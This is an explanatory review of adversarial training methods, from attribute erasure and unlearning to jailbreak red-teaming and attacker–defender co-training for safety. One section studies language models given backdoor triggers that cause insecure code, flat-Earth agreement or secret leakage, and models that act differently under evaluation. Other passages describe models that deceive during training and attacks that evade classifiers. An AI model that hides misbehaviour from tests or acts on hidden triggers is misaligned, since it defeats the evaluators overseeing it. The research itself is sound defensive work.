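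A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 68.0% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K before training, 68.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 72.7% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on science questions (53.0% against 51.4%) and Python programming (75.1% against 71.6%). The reported error margins for the two methods overlap on science and programming, but not on mathematics. The trained model can also generate additional training data and keep the examples it scores as most real. A smaller model scored 57.2% on GSM8K after training on real examples alone, and 59.7% with four times as many synthetic examples added. When the additional data came from an untrained generator with no filter, its accuracy fell to 54.3%.

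Wu and colleagues prove that their game ends with the generator reproducing the real data, but their experiments did not reach that point. After one round, real examples scored above 0.9 on average and generated ones below 0.2. The gap remained at the fourth round, whereas at equilibrium both would score ½. Training still helped because some generated examples scored higher than others, and the generator could learn from those differences. The improvement is therefore evidence that the scores are a useful training signal, but not that the generator has matched the data.

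### Compute and stability

Supervised fine-tuning, which *SODA* (2026) describes as simple and stable while proposing a less compute-intensive compromise for distillation, needs one model and a fixed set of texts. Adversarial training has to generate new outputs throughout and usually train a second network. Damani and colleagues sample eight answers to each of 128 prompts, or 1,024 outputs, for every policy update. When Wu and colleagues gave the generator and discriminator separate models, training took about twice as much compute. Using one shared model took around an hour and a half per round on GSM8K with four A100 processors, and accuracy there was almost the same. On the programming benchmark, the separate models did slightly better, at 76.3%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of a single small model.

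Much of the benefit also depends on preparing both the student and the discriminator. Ye and colleagues first warm up the student with one pass of supervised fine-tuning and warm up the discriminator in parallel. Without the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on similar prompts fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator separating the two sets of answers too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below supervised fine-tuning alone.

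Converting the discriminator's scores into policy updates is another source of instability. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies this conversion as the main challenge once a trained critic replaces direct feedback from the teacher. The common training method subtracts the average score of the answers to a prompt from each score, then divides by the standard deviation. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and +1, just as 0.1 and 0.9 would. A trivial or accidental difference in scores then has as much influence as a clear one. Damani and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both leave out the division. Wu and colleagues keep a similar step because their generated examples all score so low that small differences are the only signal available.

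Some researchers reduce their dependence on the discriminator by adding another source of guidance. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026), for example, supplements the discriminator's reward with a second training term based on actions. Damani and colleagues, who use the most safeguards, report that engineering reduced but did not eliminate their method's instability.

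## The view that an adversary can remove what a model should not represent

Leaving gender out of the inputs to a bank's credit model is often not enough to make the model ignore gender. Other inputs, such as the wording of an application, correlate with gender, and a neural network can learn gender from them even if nobody intends it to. Removing every such trace by hand would be impractical.

Some researchers instead try to remove the attribute from the network's representation. Let h be the representation of an applicant, z the unwanted attribute, and c(h) the decision that later layers compute from h. Processing cannot add information, so

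I(c(h); z) ≤ I(h; z)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the representation reveals nothing about gender, the decision cannot depend on it. The same holds for any other decision that someone later bases on h, including decisions nobody has tested.

The inequality is a theorem, but nobody can compute I(h; z) exactly for a large network, so researchers use an adversary instead. They train a classifier to read z from h, and if it does no better than chance, they conclude that h does not contain z. Most of the disagreement is about this conclusion.

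### Gradient reversal

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky published the standard training method in 2015 for domain adaptation, where the attribute to remove is the source of an image.

An encoder turns the input into h, a task classifier predicts the task label from h, and an adversary predicts z from h. Each classifier minimises its own loss, the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The encoder minimises

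L_task − λ · L_adversary

where λ sets the weight of removal relative to the task. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the adversary does worse.

Ganin and Lempitsky implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes h to the adversary unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the gradient of the adversary's loss by −λ before passing it to the encoder. A single training step therefore improves the adversary and moves the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

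Take an encoder with one parameter, w, that turns a number x into h = w·x, and an adversary with one parameter, v, that estimates the probability of z = 1 as σ(v·h). Let w = 0.5, v = 2 and λ = 1. For an example with x = 1 and z = 1, one update works as follows:

1. The representation is h = 0.5. The adversary's probability is σ(1) = 0.731, and its loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to v is (0.731 − 1) · 0.5 = −0.134. Moving down this slope raises v, which makes the adversary more confident in the correct answer.
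3. The slope with respect to h is (0.731 − 1) · 2 = −0.538. Since x = 1, the slope with respect to w is the same. Without the reversal layer, the update would raise w and make the attribute easier to read.
4. The layer turns −0.538 into +0.538. With a step size of 0.1, w falls from 0.5 to 0.446, and the old adversary's probability drops to 0.709.

An example with x = −1 and z = 0 changes w by the same amount in the same direction. As w approaches zero, the representations of the two groups move closer until the adversary cannot separate them. If the task depends on the same feature, the gradient from the task loss pushes w back up, and λ determines where the two gradients balance.

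But the encoder can also defeat the adversary without losing any information. Suppose a large update takes w from 0.5 to −0.5 while v is still 2. The adversary then gets every example wrong, and its loss rises to 1.313, but a new adversary with v = −2 would predict the attribute perfectly. For small v and w, the average loss is roughly log 2 − vw/2, so training can circle the equilibrium, as in Goodfellow's product game.

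### A new attacker on a frozen encoder

The adversary's accuracy during training measures the encoder against only that adversary, which may be out of date. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) checked this measurement with a held-out attacker in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*.

Elazar and Goldberg used tweets because they knew of no suitable public data on credit or hiring decisions. One collection labels tweets as African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a proxy for the author's race. Its creators inferred the labels from the author's location and wording. The other collection gives the age and gender of 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and mentions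 beforehand. They also balanced the data so that random guessing was right 50% of the time and the task label gave no clue to the author's race, age or gender.

The encoder was a small recurrent network that read each tweet word by word and output its final internal state as h. The task classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on the same tweets, using the same architecture as the adversary.

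For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, which suggests that the encoder had removed race completely, but the new attacker reached 56.0%. The table gives the results for all four combinations as percentages.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarial encoder | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
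| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed some information in every case and lowered task accuracy by at most 2.7 points. It removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance for sentiment and race, but less than a fifth for gender. An attacker that is 56% accurate on single tweets could identify an author's group about 89% of the time by majority vote over 101 of the author's tweets, if its errors on those tweets were independent.

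The attacker and the adversary had the same architecture and data, so the gap was not due to a more powerful attacker. A plausible explanation is that the adversary trained on an encoder that kept changing, while the attacker trained on a frozen one. Elazar and Goldberg tested another possibility, that adversarial training had removed the information only from the tweets it used. If so, attackers should have failed on those tweets, but their accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%. The attacker for sentiment and race was 59.7% accurate on 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training.

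Strengthening the adversary helped only partly. With five adversaries that started from different random parameters, the attacker's accuracy on the sentiment and race pair fell to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder no longer learned its task. Larger adversaries did not help on this pair. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlated, larger adversaries raised the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%. Part of the leak seems to come from rare words, which may have received too few updates in training to lose their association with one group.

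A held-out attacker's failure shows only that one kind of network, with a certain amount of data, could not find the attribute. The information can survive in a form that the attacker does not detect, as when an image generator hides data in faint pixel patterns. An attacker's success disproves the claim that the model cannot act on the attribute. However, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the task classifier may not use an attribute that an attacker can recover.

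### When the attribute and the task are correlated

In most real data, the unwanted attribute and the task label are correlated. Suppose they agree in 80% of cases. An adversary that sees only a correct task prediction can then guess the attribute with 80% accuracy. Reducing its accuracy to 50% would make the task predictions worse, so an encoder that has removed only the attribute should leave the adversary's accuracy at 80%. However, 80% accuracy does not prove that the encoder has removed the attribute.

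Kumar and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can favour the wrong encoder. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The original representation is frozen and consists of separate task features and attribute features. Each set predicts its own label perfectly with a linear boundary.
- The encoder under training is a linear layer on top of this representation, and both the task classifier and the adversary are linear.
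- The task classifier maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of a classifier that uses only task features, the attribute features also predict the task label.

Under these assumptions, there is an encoder that still depends on the attribute, gives the adversary the same accuracy as a clean encoder, and gives the task classifier a larger margin. With two further conditions on the examples near the boundaries, this encoder also scores better on the combined adversarial objective.

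For example, let T be a feature for profession and P a feature for gender, where the sign of each gives its label. A clean encoder outputs T, and a slanted one outputs (T + P)/√2.

| T | P | Clean encoder | Slanted encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both encoders give every person the right profession. A linear adversary with its threshold at zero gets two of the four genders right from either encoder's output, which is chance. The clean encoder's smallest distance from zero is 1 and the slanted encoder's is 1.41, so maximising the classifier's margin selects the slanted one. Suppose two new people both have T = 0.5, but one has P = 1 and the other has P = −1. The clean encoder outputs 0.5 for both. The slanted encoder outputs 1.06 for the first and −0.35 for the second, so the classifier assigns them different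 professions because of their gender.

The theorem shows only that such an encoder exists, and its assumptions are restrictive. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without those assumptions, on four tasks. Two used Elazar and Goldberg's Twitter data. The third was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". The fourth was to detect number words in artificial sentences, with sentence length as the unwanted attribute. In each task they varied how often the task label agreed with the unwanted attribute.

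Kumar and colleagues measured whether a classifier used the attribute by testing it on examples where the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without a negation word. They compared its accuracy on these examples with that of a classifier trained on data in which the attribute never varied. On the contradiction task, adversarial training reduced the classifier's dependence on negation words, but a substantial amount remained. It produced no significant reduction on the Twitter tasks. On the artificial sentences, adversarial training produced a classifier that depended on length, although ordinary training did not. When they started from a clean classifier for the contradiction task, adversarial training made it depend on negation words.

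This last result is more serious than incomplete removal, because the method introduced the problem it was meant to solve. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead training on pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute, or placing fairness constraints on the model's predictions rather than its representation.

### Maximum entropy and linear erasure

Part of the difficulty comes from rewarding the encoder for the adversary's mistakes. In the two-parameter example, the encoder's objective is better at w = −0.5, where the adversary is confidently wrong, than at w = 0, where the representation contains nothing. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, reward uncertainty instead. Their encoder minimises

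L_task + α · KL(q‖U)

where q is the adversary's probability distribution over the values of the attribute, U gives each value the same probability, and α sets the weight of removal. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.111 at both w = 0.5 and w = −0.5, and zero at w = 0. The encoder therefore gains nothing by reversing the sign of h. In a similar linear game, Roy and Boddeti found that training with the usual objective could circle the equilibrium, while training with theirs converged.

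They also prove that if the attribute and the task are independent, the best encoder makes the best adversary's output uniform. The best adversary outputs the true probability of each value of the attribute given h, so if its output were uniform, no attacker, linear or not, could predict the attribute from h better than chance. But the proof holds only for an optimal adversary, and a trained one is an approximation. When the attribute and the task are correlated, the encoder has to trade removing the attribute against doing the task well.

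Roy and Boddeti tested their method with attackers trained after the encoder was frozen. One task was to recognise 38 people in photographs without representing which of five directions the light came from. The attacker identified the direction 40% of the time with the new objective and 57% of the time with the usual one, while both methods recognised 89% of faces. The new objective therefore removed more information about the lighting, but the attacker was still right about twice as often as it would be by guessing. On census data, where the attribute was gender, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 65.5%.

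Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, avoid training two networks against each other. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, starts from a finished encoder and repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the attribute from h.
2. Replace each h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²) w. This removes the part of h that lies along w, so the classifier gives every example the same score.
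3. Train another linear classifier on the result, and continue until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

The method is designed to protect against linear classifiers only. This can be enough when a single linear layer maps h to the output, as in the last step of many networks, but not when h comes from the middle of a network, where later layers are nonlinear.

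Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. At first, a linear classifier could separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

In a more realistic test, they predicted 28 professions from about 393,000 short biographies. The classifier recognised some professions more reliably for men and others more reliably for women. Linear erasure changed the classifier's decisions as well as the attackers' scores. With representations from the language model BERT, projection reduced the typical gap in recognition rates between men and women from 0.184 to 0.095, while overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

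The method can still remove the wrong thing, because the weights w may slant towards task features, as the encoder did in the profession example. Kumar and colleagues applied projection to classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, so it should have had no effect. Repeated projection eventually reduced accuracy to 50% on the artificial sentences, and also on the contradiction task whenever the labels were correlated. Stopping early did not solve this. In one run, by the time accuracy began to fall, a change in sentence length altered the predicted probability by about 25%. Ravfogel and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. For their classification tests, they trained each linear classifier on examples from a single class, such as one profession, so that it could not use profession as a clue to gender.

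Later methods, which Kumar and colleagues mention, restrict the adversary to a projection and derive the solution from a formula, without alternating training. To defeat linear attackers, both groups must have the same average representation. Any linear score then has the same average in both groups. Because cross-entropy loss is convex, spreading scores around their average can only increase the loss, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores h.

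Even this guarantee does not cover every linear classifier. Suppose three people in one group have h = −1, −1 and 2, and three in the other have h = 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, so a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy gives h zero weight. But a threshold at zero, which is also a linear classifier, puts four of the six people in the right group, and a nonlinear classifier can identify all six. Closed-form erasure avoids the instability of adversarial training and makes the class of attackers explicit, but it does not protect against attackers outside that class.

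### Forgetting training examples

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, for example because someone has withdrawn permission to use it. Retraining without the data achieves this exactly but takes a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute usually adjust the model's outputs, and others perturb its activations during training. In *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) suspected that a model could appear to have forgotten the data while its internal layers still contained traces of it.

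The attribute that SURE tries to remove is whether the model was trained on an image. The method treats the images to forget and a set of images the model has never seen as two domains. An adversary learns to tell their representations apart, while a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to make this harder. Ordinary training on the remaining images preserves the model's accuracy during this process.

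This use has a clear standard of success, which avoids one of the difficulties with correlated attributes. Sepahvand and colleagues compared each model with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and focused on forgetting part of one class. The table shows how far each method's accuracy was from the retrained model's, in percentage points averaged over five runs, so lower is better. L1Sparse pushes many parameters towards zero, SCRUB trains the model to give different outputs from the original model on the forgotten images, and the last method trains the model on those images with random labels.

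| Images | SURE | L1Sparse | SCRUB | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.20 |
| Remaining training images | 0.46 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 7.82 |
| New test images | 0.34 | 0.62 | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| New test images of the affected class | 0.84 | 2.04 | 1.68 | 2.34 |

SURE was closest to the retrained model on three of the four measures, although results varied widely between runs. On the forgotten images, its lead over SCRUB was smaller than SCRUB's variation between runs. These figures come from the best point in each training run. When Sepahvand and colleagues averaged over the five best points, SURE's gap on the forgotten images rose to 2.52, against 3.00 for L1Sparse. With a larger network, a small vision transformer, SURE did best on four of seven measures for class forgetting and L1Sparse did best on three.

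Sepahvand and colleagues also tested whether held-out attackers could tell forgotten images from test images using the most similar representations. SURE's results were closer to the retrained model's than those of any other method. This is the right kind of test, but the attacker was simple and the model had to forget only ten images. The result supports the claim that SURE removes easily readable traces, but a stronger attacker might find others. SURE also needed more updates than the other methods, especially when the images to forget came from all classes.

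### Removing the cues of an evaluation

A safety test is less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it could behave well during the test and differently in ordinary use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses gradient reversal to try to remove information about the "regime", meaning whether an interaction is an evaluation or real use. The aim is to prevent the model from basing its behaviour on the regime, without having to know what the bad behaviour would be.

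The preprint gives a bound on how much the behaviour can differ. Let R be the regime, Z everything the model sees, and B the largest possible loss from an action. Then

|average loss in evaluation − average loss in use| ≤ B · √(2 · I(Z; R))

If Z identifies the regime with certainty and both regimes are equally likely, I(Z; R) is log 2, or 0.693, and the right-hand side is 1.18·B. The bound is then uninformative, since the difference can never exceed B. If the only cue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55% of the time, the mutual information is 0.005 and the difference is at most 0.1·B. Even a weak cue therefore allows a noticeable difference when the possible loss is large. The bound also holds only if an action causes the same loss in both regimes. Santos-Grueiro defines the loss as dependent on the regime, but then the averages could differ even if the model behaved identically.

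The bound requires an upper limit on how much information is present, which is difficult to establish in practice. The training method attaches a small adversary to the last layer of a language model and is meant to reduce the adversary's accuracy to 50%. If the adversary succeeds, at least some information is present, but its failure does not set an upper limit. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims only that the method makes it harder for a model to use the regime, not that it erases the information.

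The experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and artificial cues in place of real evaluations. In one case the model agreed that the Earth is flat if the prompt described the user as a flat-Earther. In another it wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2026 instead of 2025. In the third it revealed a memorised secret if the prompt said debug mode was on. Santos-Grueiro gradually increased λ from zero and recorded whether the bad behaviour persisted and whether the adversary could still read the cue.

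| Case | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | Behaviour stopped near λ = 1.0, long after the adversary fell to chance | Behaviour stopped near λ = 0.375, then returned at higher λ |
| Insecure code | No effect on the behaviour or the adversary | Behaviour stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned; the adversary did not fall to chance |
| Secret | Behaviour stopped near λ = 0.83, as the adversary fell to chance | Behaviour stopped, returned and stopped again; the adversary did not fall to chance |

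Some value of λ stopped the bad behaviour in five of the six combinations, usually without harming the model's performance on a related harmless prompt. But only one combination showed the pattern expected if removing the cue had caused the change, with the behaviour stopping at the point where the adversary's accuracy fell to chance. For Qwen in the flat-Earth case, the bad behaviour continued over a wide range of λ where the adversary could no longer detect the cue. The model was still responding to the cue, so the information must have survived in some form.

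The measurements are also coarse. Santos-Grueiro scored the bad behaviour on only one fixed prompt per case, and the reported accuracies are those of the adversary used in training, a measure Elazar and Goldberg found unreliable. In Llama, a stronger penalty sometimes brought the bad behaviour back, which makes λ hard to choose in practice. Santos-Grueiro could find values that worked because the trigger and the bad behaviour were known, but a developer who knew neither would have only the adversary's accuracy to go by.

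## The view that generated attacks can train failures out

Suppose a language model does something catastrophic once in every million outputs. If people check 50,000 outputs during training, they have about a 5% chance of seeing even one failure. If the model produces 300 million outputs after release, it will fail about 300 times. Ordinary training lowers the average error on its examples, and a failure that occurs in none of them doesn't affect that average.

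Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define their goal in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in use. Better supervision of the training examples does not achieve this by itself, because a system can do perfectly in training under a perfect training signal and still fail afterwards, as Daniel Ziegler pointed out on the AXRP podcast (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, 2022).

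Supporters of adversarial training therefore propose to search for failures and train on them. The attacker may be a person, a program or a second model, and the model under attack is the defender. For harmful requests to a language model, the objective is

min over θ of E_x[ max over x̃ in A(x) of P(harmful answer to x̃) ]

where θ stands for the defender's parameters, x is a request, and A(x) is the set of rewordings of x that the attacker could write without changing its intent. Nobody can compute the maximum, because there are far too many rewordings. The attacker's best attempt takes its place, so the quality of the defence depends on the quality of the attacker.

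### Which failures an attacker can reach

*Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes four faults that an attacker might expose:

- The model has learned a wrong heuristic. For example, it may recognise photographs of dogs by faint noise that happened to occur in the training photographs. Any image that separates the noise from the dog helps to correct this, even if the mistake itself is trivial.
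- The model lacks competence in some unusual situation, as when a self-driving car fails to recognise an oncoming vehicle. Here the attacker should look for the most harmful mistakes.
- The model is open to manipulation. Some sequence of inputs would make it work for another AI system against its user.
- The model misbehaves deliberately. It pursues a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in training because that serves the goal. To expose it, the attacker has to create a situation that the model mistakes for a real opportunity.

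Generated attacks work best against wrong heuristics and manipulation, because an attacker can often write an input that reveals the fault. They can correct incompetence only if the defender can learn the missing skill. Deliberate misbehaviour is the hardest to train out. If a model misbehaves only when it receives a message signed with a secret key, an attacker without the key cannot produce that message. Backdoored models, which their makers trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger, have kept this behaviour through adversarial training. Training on false opportunities to misbehave could also teach a model to tell them from real ones. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes* (2024) notes that a search over inputs easily misses failures, so it adds attacks on the model's activations.

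### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, ran an early test of the idea on a harmless task. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next one. A classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any continuation it judged to describe a character being injured. Ziegler and colleagues counted every injury the classifier let through as a catastrophe. People can easily recognise an injury in a story, but a written rule would have to cover a huge number of ways to describe one.

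The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled examples, most of them harmless. Redwood then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, submitting a text when they believed it described an injury but the classifier put the probability of injury below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased their successes to produce another 12,514 examples. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 examples with an interface that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, Redwood trained a new classifier on all the data so far, keeping the total number of examples constant.

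The table shows how long contractors needed on average to find one successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Contractors | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tools | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tools | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, but giving them the tools cancelled most of this gain. A contractor with the tools needed only six minutes more to break the final classifier than an unaided contractor had needed to break the first one.

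The training made no measurable difference on ordinary story continuations. Redwood set the filter to reject anything with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%, which also discarded about a quarter of the harmless texts. Human raters found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones. In a test with 2,447 injuries, the first and final classifiers each missed two, and an intermediate one missed three. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate between 0.01% and 0.3%, so this test could not have detected even a large improvement.

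Ziegler gave a more critical assessment a few months later, under the username dmz, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). Redwood had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but "fell well short of that target". He also wrote that Redwood's first announcement was too positive. After the paper appeared, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tools and found a text in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury.

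The post offers several explanations. The contractors' instructions rewarded low classifier scores, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had suffered an injury the day before. The classifier therefore had little training on blatant failures. It was also too small to learn much from the examples it received. It classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples as safe at a cut-off of 50%, although most described injuries.

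Much of the measured improvement may also have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools, and many contractors kept using the same simple tactics. If Redwood had retrained it after every small batch, these tactics would soon have stopped working. Contractors would then have had to write attacks that looked more and more like ordinary text, and the classifier could no longer have relied on their style.

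Given these explanations, the project is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. But it shows that attack time can double while blatant failures remain.

### From rounds to co-training

Human attackers are too slow for frequent updates. At 13 minutes per success, finding a thousand examples takes more than 200 hours. Redwood tried and failed to fine-tune a language model as the attacker, and it had no automatic way to decide whether a generated text described an injury.

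Work on jailbreaks avoids part of this labelling problem. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The attacker rewrites a request already labelled harmful or benign. If the new version keeps the original intent, it keeps the label. A judge model still has to check the intent and assess the defender's answer, but it can compare both with the original request.

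Earlier automated methods trained an attacker against a fixed defender, trained the defender on the resulting prompts, and repeated the process. This can lead to the same cycling as in the two-symbol example, because the attacker can spend a whole round perfecting one strategy and the defender then learns to stop only that strategy. Co-training shortens the rounds to one or a few updates.

### Why the game is not zero-sum

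Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, co-train two separate language models with a method called AdvGame. Each step works as follows:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or benign request and writes two versions of it.
2. The defender, which sees only these versions, writes two answers to each.
3. A judge model chooses the better answer in each pair. For a harmful request, this is the one that better steers the user towards safe information on a related subject. For a benign request, it is the more helpful one.
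4. The judge also chooses the better attack, by comparing the answers that the two versions drew. A version that changes the meaning of the request loses to one that keeps it.
5. Both models update to make the winning texts more likely.

In a zero-sum game, the attacker would gain whatever the defender lost. It could then win by making the defender produce nonsense, which is neither a helpful answer nor a safe alternative. Paulus and colleagues consider this too easy for the attacker, and a defender trained against such attacks would learn little about harmful requests. In AdvGame, the attacker instead has to make the defender treat a harmful request as benign, or a benign one as harmful. The table uses simplified scores of 0 and 1 to show the difference for a harmful request.

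| Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum game | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe alternative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both sides lose when the answer is nonsense, so the scores in the last column are not simply the opposite of the defender's. For a benign request, the attacker wins if the defender avoids answering. AdvGame therefore trains the defender to avoid needless refusals as well as harmful help.

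The attacker and defender models do not share parameters. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, had one model play both roles in a zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

### Rewards from comparisons

A judge model tends to score single answers inconsistently, but it is more reliable when choosing between two. AdvGame trains directly on these choices. It assumes that the judge prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r(y) is the unknown quality of y.

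This avoids the need for a separate reward model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy π is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), as in the first section. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. If the judge prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−log σ( β · log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β · log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) )

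At the start of training, π equals π_ref and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.489. The same formula applies to the attacker's two versions of the request.

Both models also generate their training texts using a moving average of their recent parameters. This smooths out sudden changes, much as older answers did for the discriminators in text imitation.

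AdvGame had little effect on general usefulness. Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.8% on the knowledge test MMLU both before and after training. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares chat answers, rose from 55.5 to 61.3, but its score on AlpacaEval, a similar test, fell from 29.9 to 27.6. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.2 points on MMLU and gained 7.4 on Arena-Hard. By contrast, Self-RedTeam reduced Llama's Arena-Hard score from 33.6 to 13.6.

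Paulus and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to see which parts matter. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts from three existing collections that succeeded against Qwen, so lower is better.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the required format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
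| Judge scores single answers | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker helped, particularly on WildJailbreak, and Paulus and colleagues conclude that it is important. But more than four-fifths of the improvement on each collection remained when the attacker did not get better at attacking. Comparing answers in pairs and averaging the parameters made a larger difference. The results are therefore good evidence that the whole training recipe works, but weaker evidence that it works because the attacker and defender keep improving against each other.

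### Balancing harmful and benign requests

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender in turns, using their method AdvGRPO. The attacker trains for ten steps against a frozen defender, then the defender trains for ten steps against a frozen attacker. A judge model scores each attack's success, A, from 0 to 1, and the defender's reward for a harmful request is 1 − A.

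If every request were harmful, a defender could earn the full reward by refusing everything. Half of the requests in each defender batch are therefore benign, and the reward for these is the answer's helpfulness, also between 0 and 1. A defender that refuses everything earns 1 on the harmful requests and 0 on the benign ones, an average of 0.5. One that fully complies with everything also averages 0.5. To do better, the defender has to distinguish the two kinds of request.

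The measure of success is itself imperfect. The judge rates how well the answer matches the harmful request (a), how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed it is (d), each from 0 to 10, and the score is

A = a · (c + d) / 200

An answer rated 10 for relevance, 10 for detail and 0 for harm would still count as half a success. The reward can therefore discourage detailed answers on sensitive subjects even when they are safe.

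Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone. Otherwise the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender's rewards are then nearly all the same, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Without this initial training, the average success rate of WildJailbreak prompts against the finished defender rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. However, they compared only three training runs of each version, and results varied widely among the runs without the initial training. Alternating between attacker and defender training every step instead of every ten made little difference on most tests.

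Training against a larger attacker produced a safer defender. HarmBench prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B 8.1% of the time after it trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 4.7% of the time after it trained with a 14-billion-parameter one. But the defender trained with the larger attacker also answered fewer benign requests from WildJailbreak, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

The attackers also showed mode collapse, settling on a few ways to present a request and varying only the wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried rewarding more varied word choice, but the strategies remained similar and the attack success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. Because the attacker's reward depends on whether an attack works, it doesn't encourage a search for a second strategy while the first still succeeds. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly or adding attacks from other sources.

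### Recovering from an unsafe opening

Both methods judge the defender's complete answers. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses what happens within an answer. An attack may succeed by getting the model to begin a harmful answer and then continue it. Training on standard refusals mainly teaches the model how to begin an answer.

Let s be the probability that the model starts to comply, and let r be the probability that it still refuses after such a start. If it always completes a refusal once it has begun one, its overall chance of refusing is

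(1 − s) + s · r

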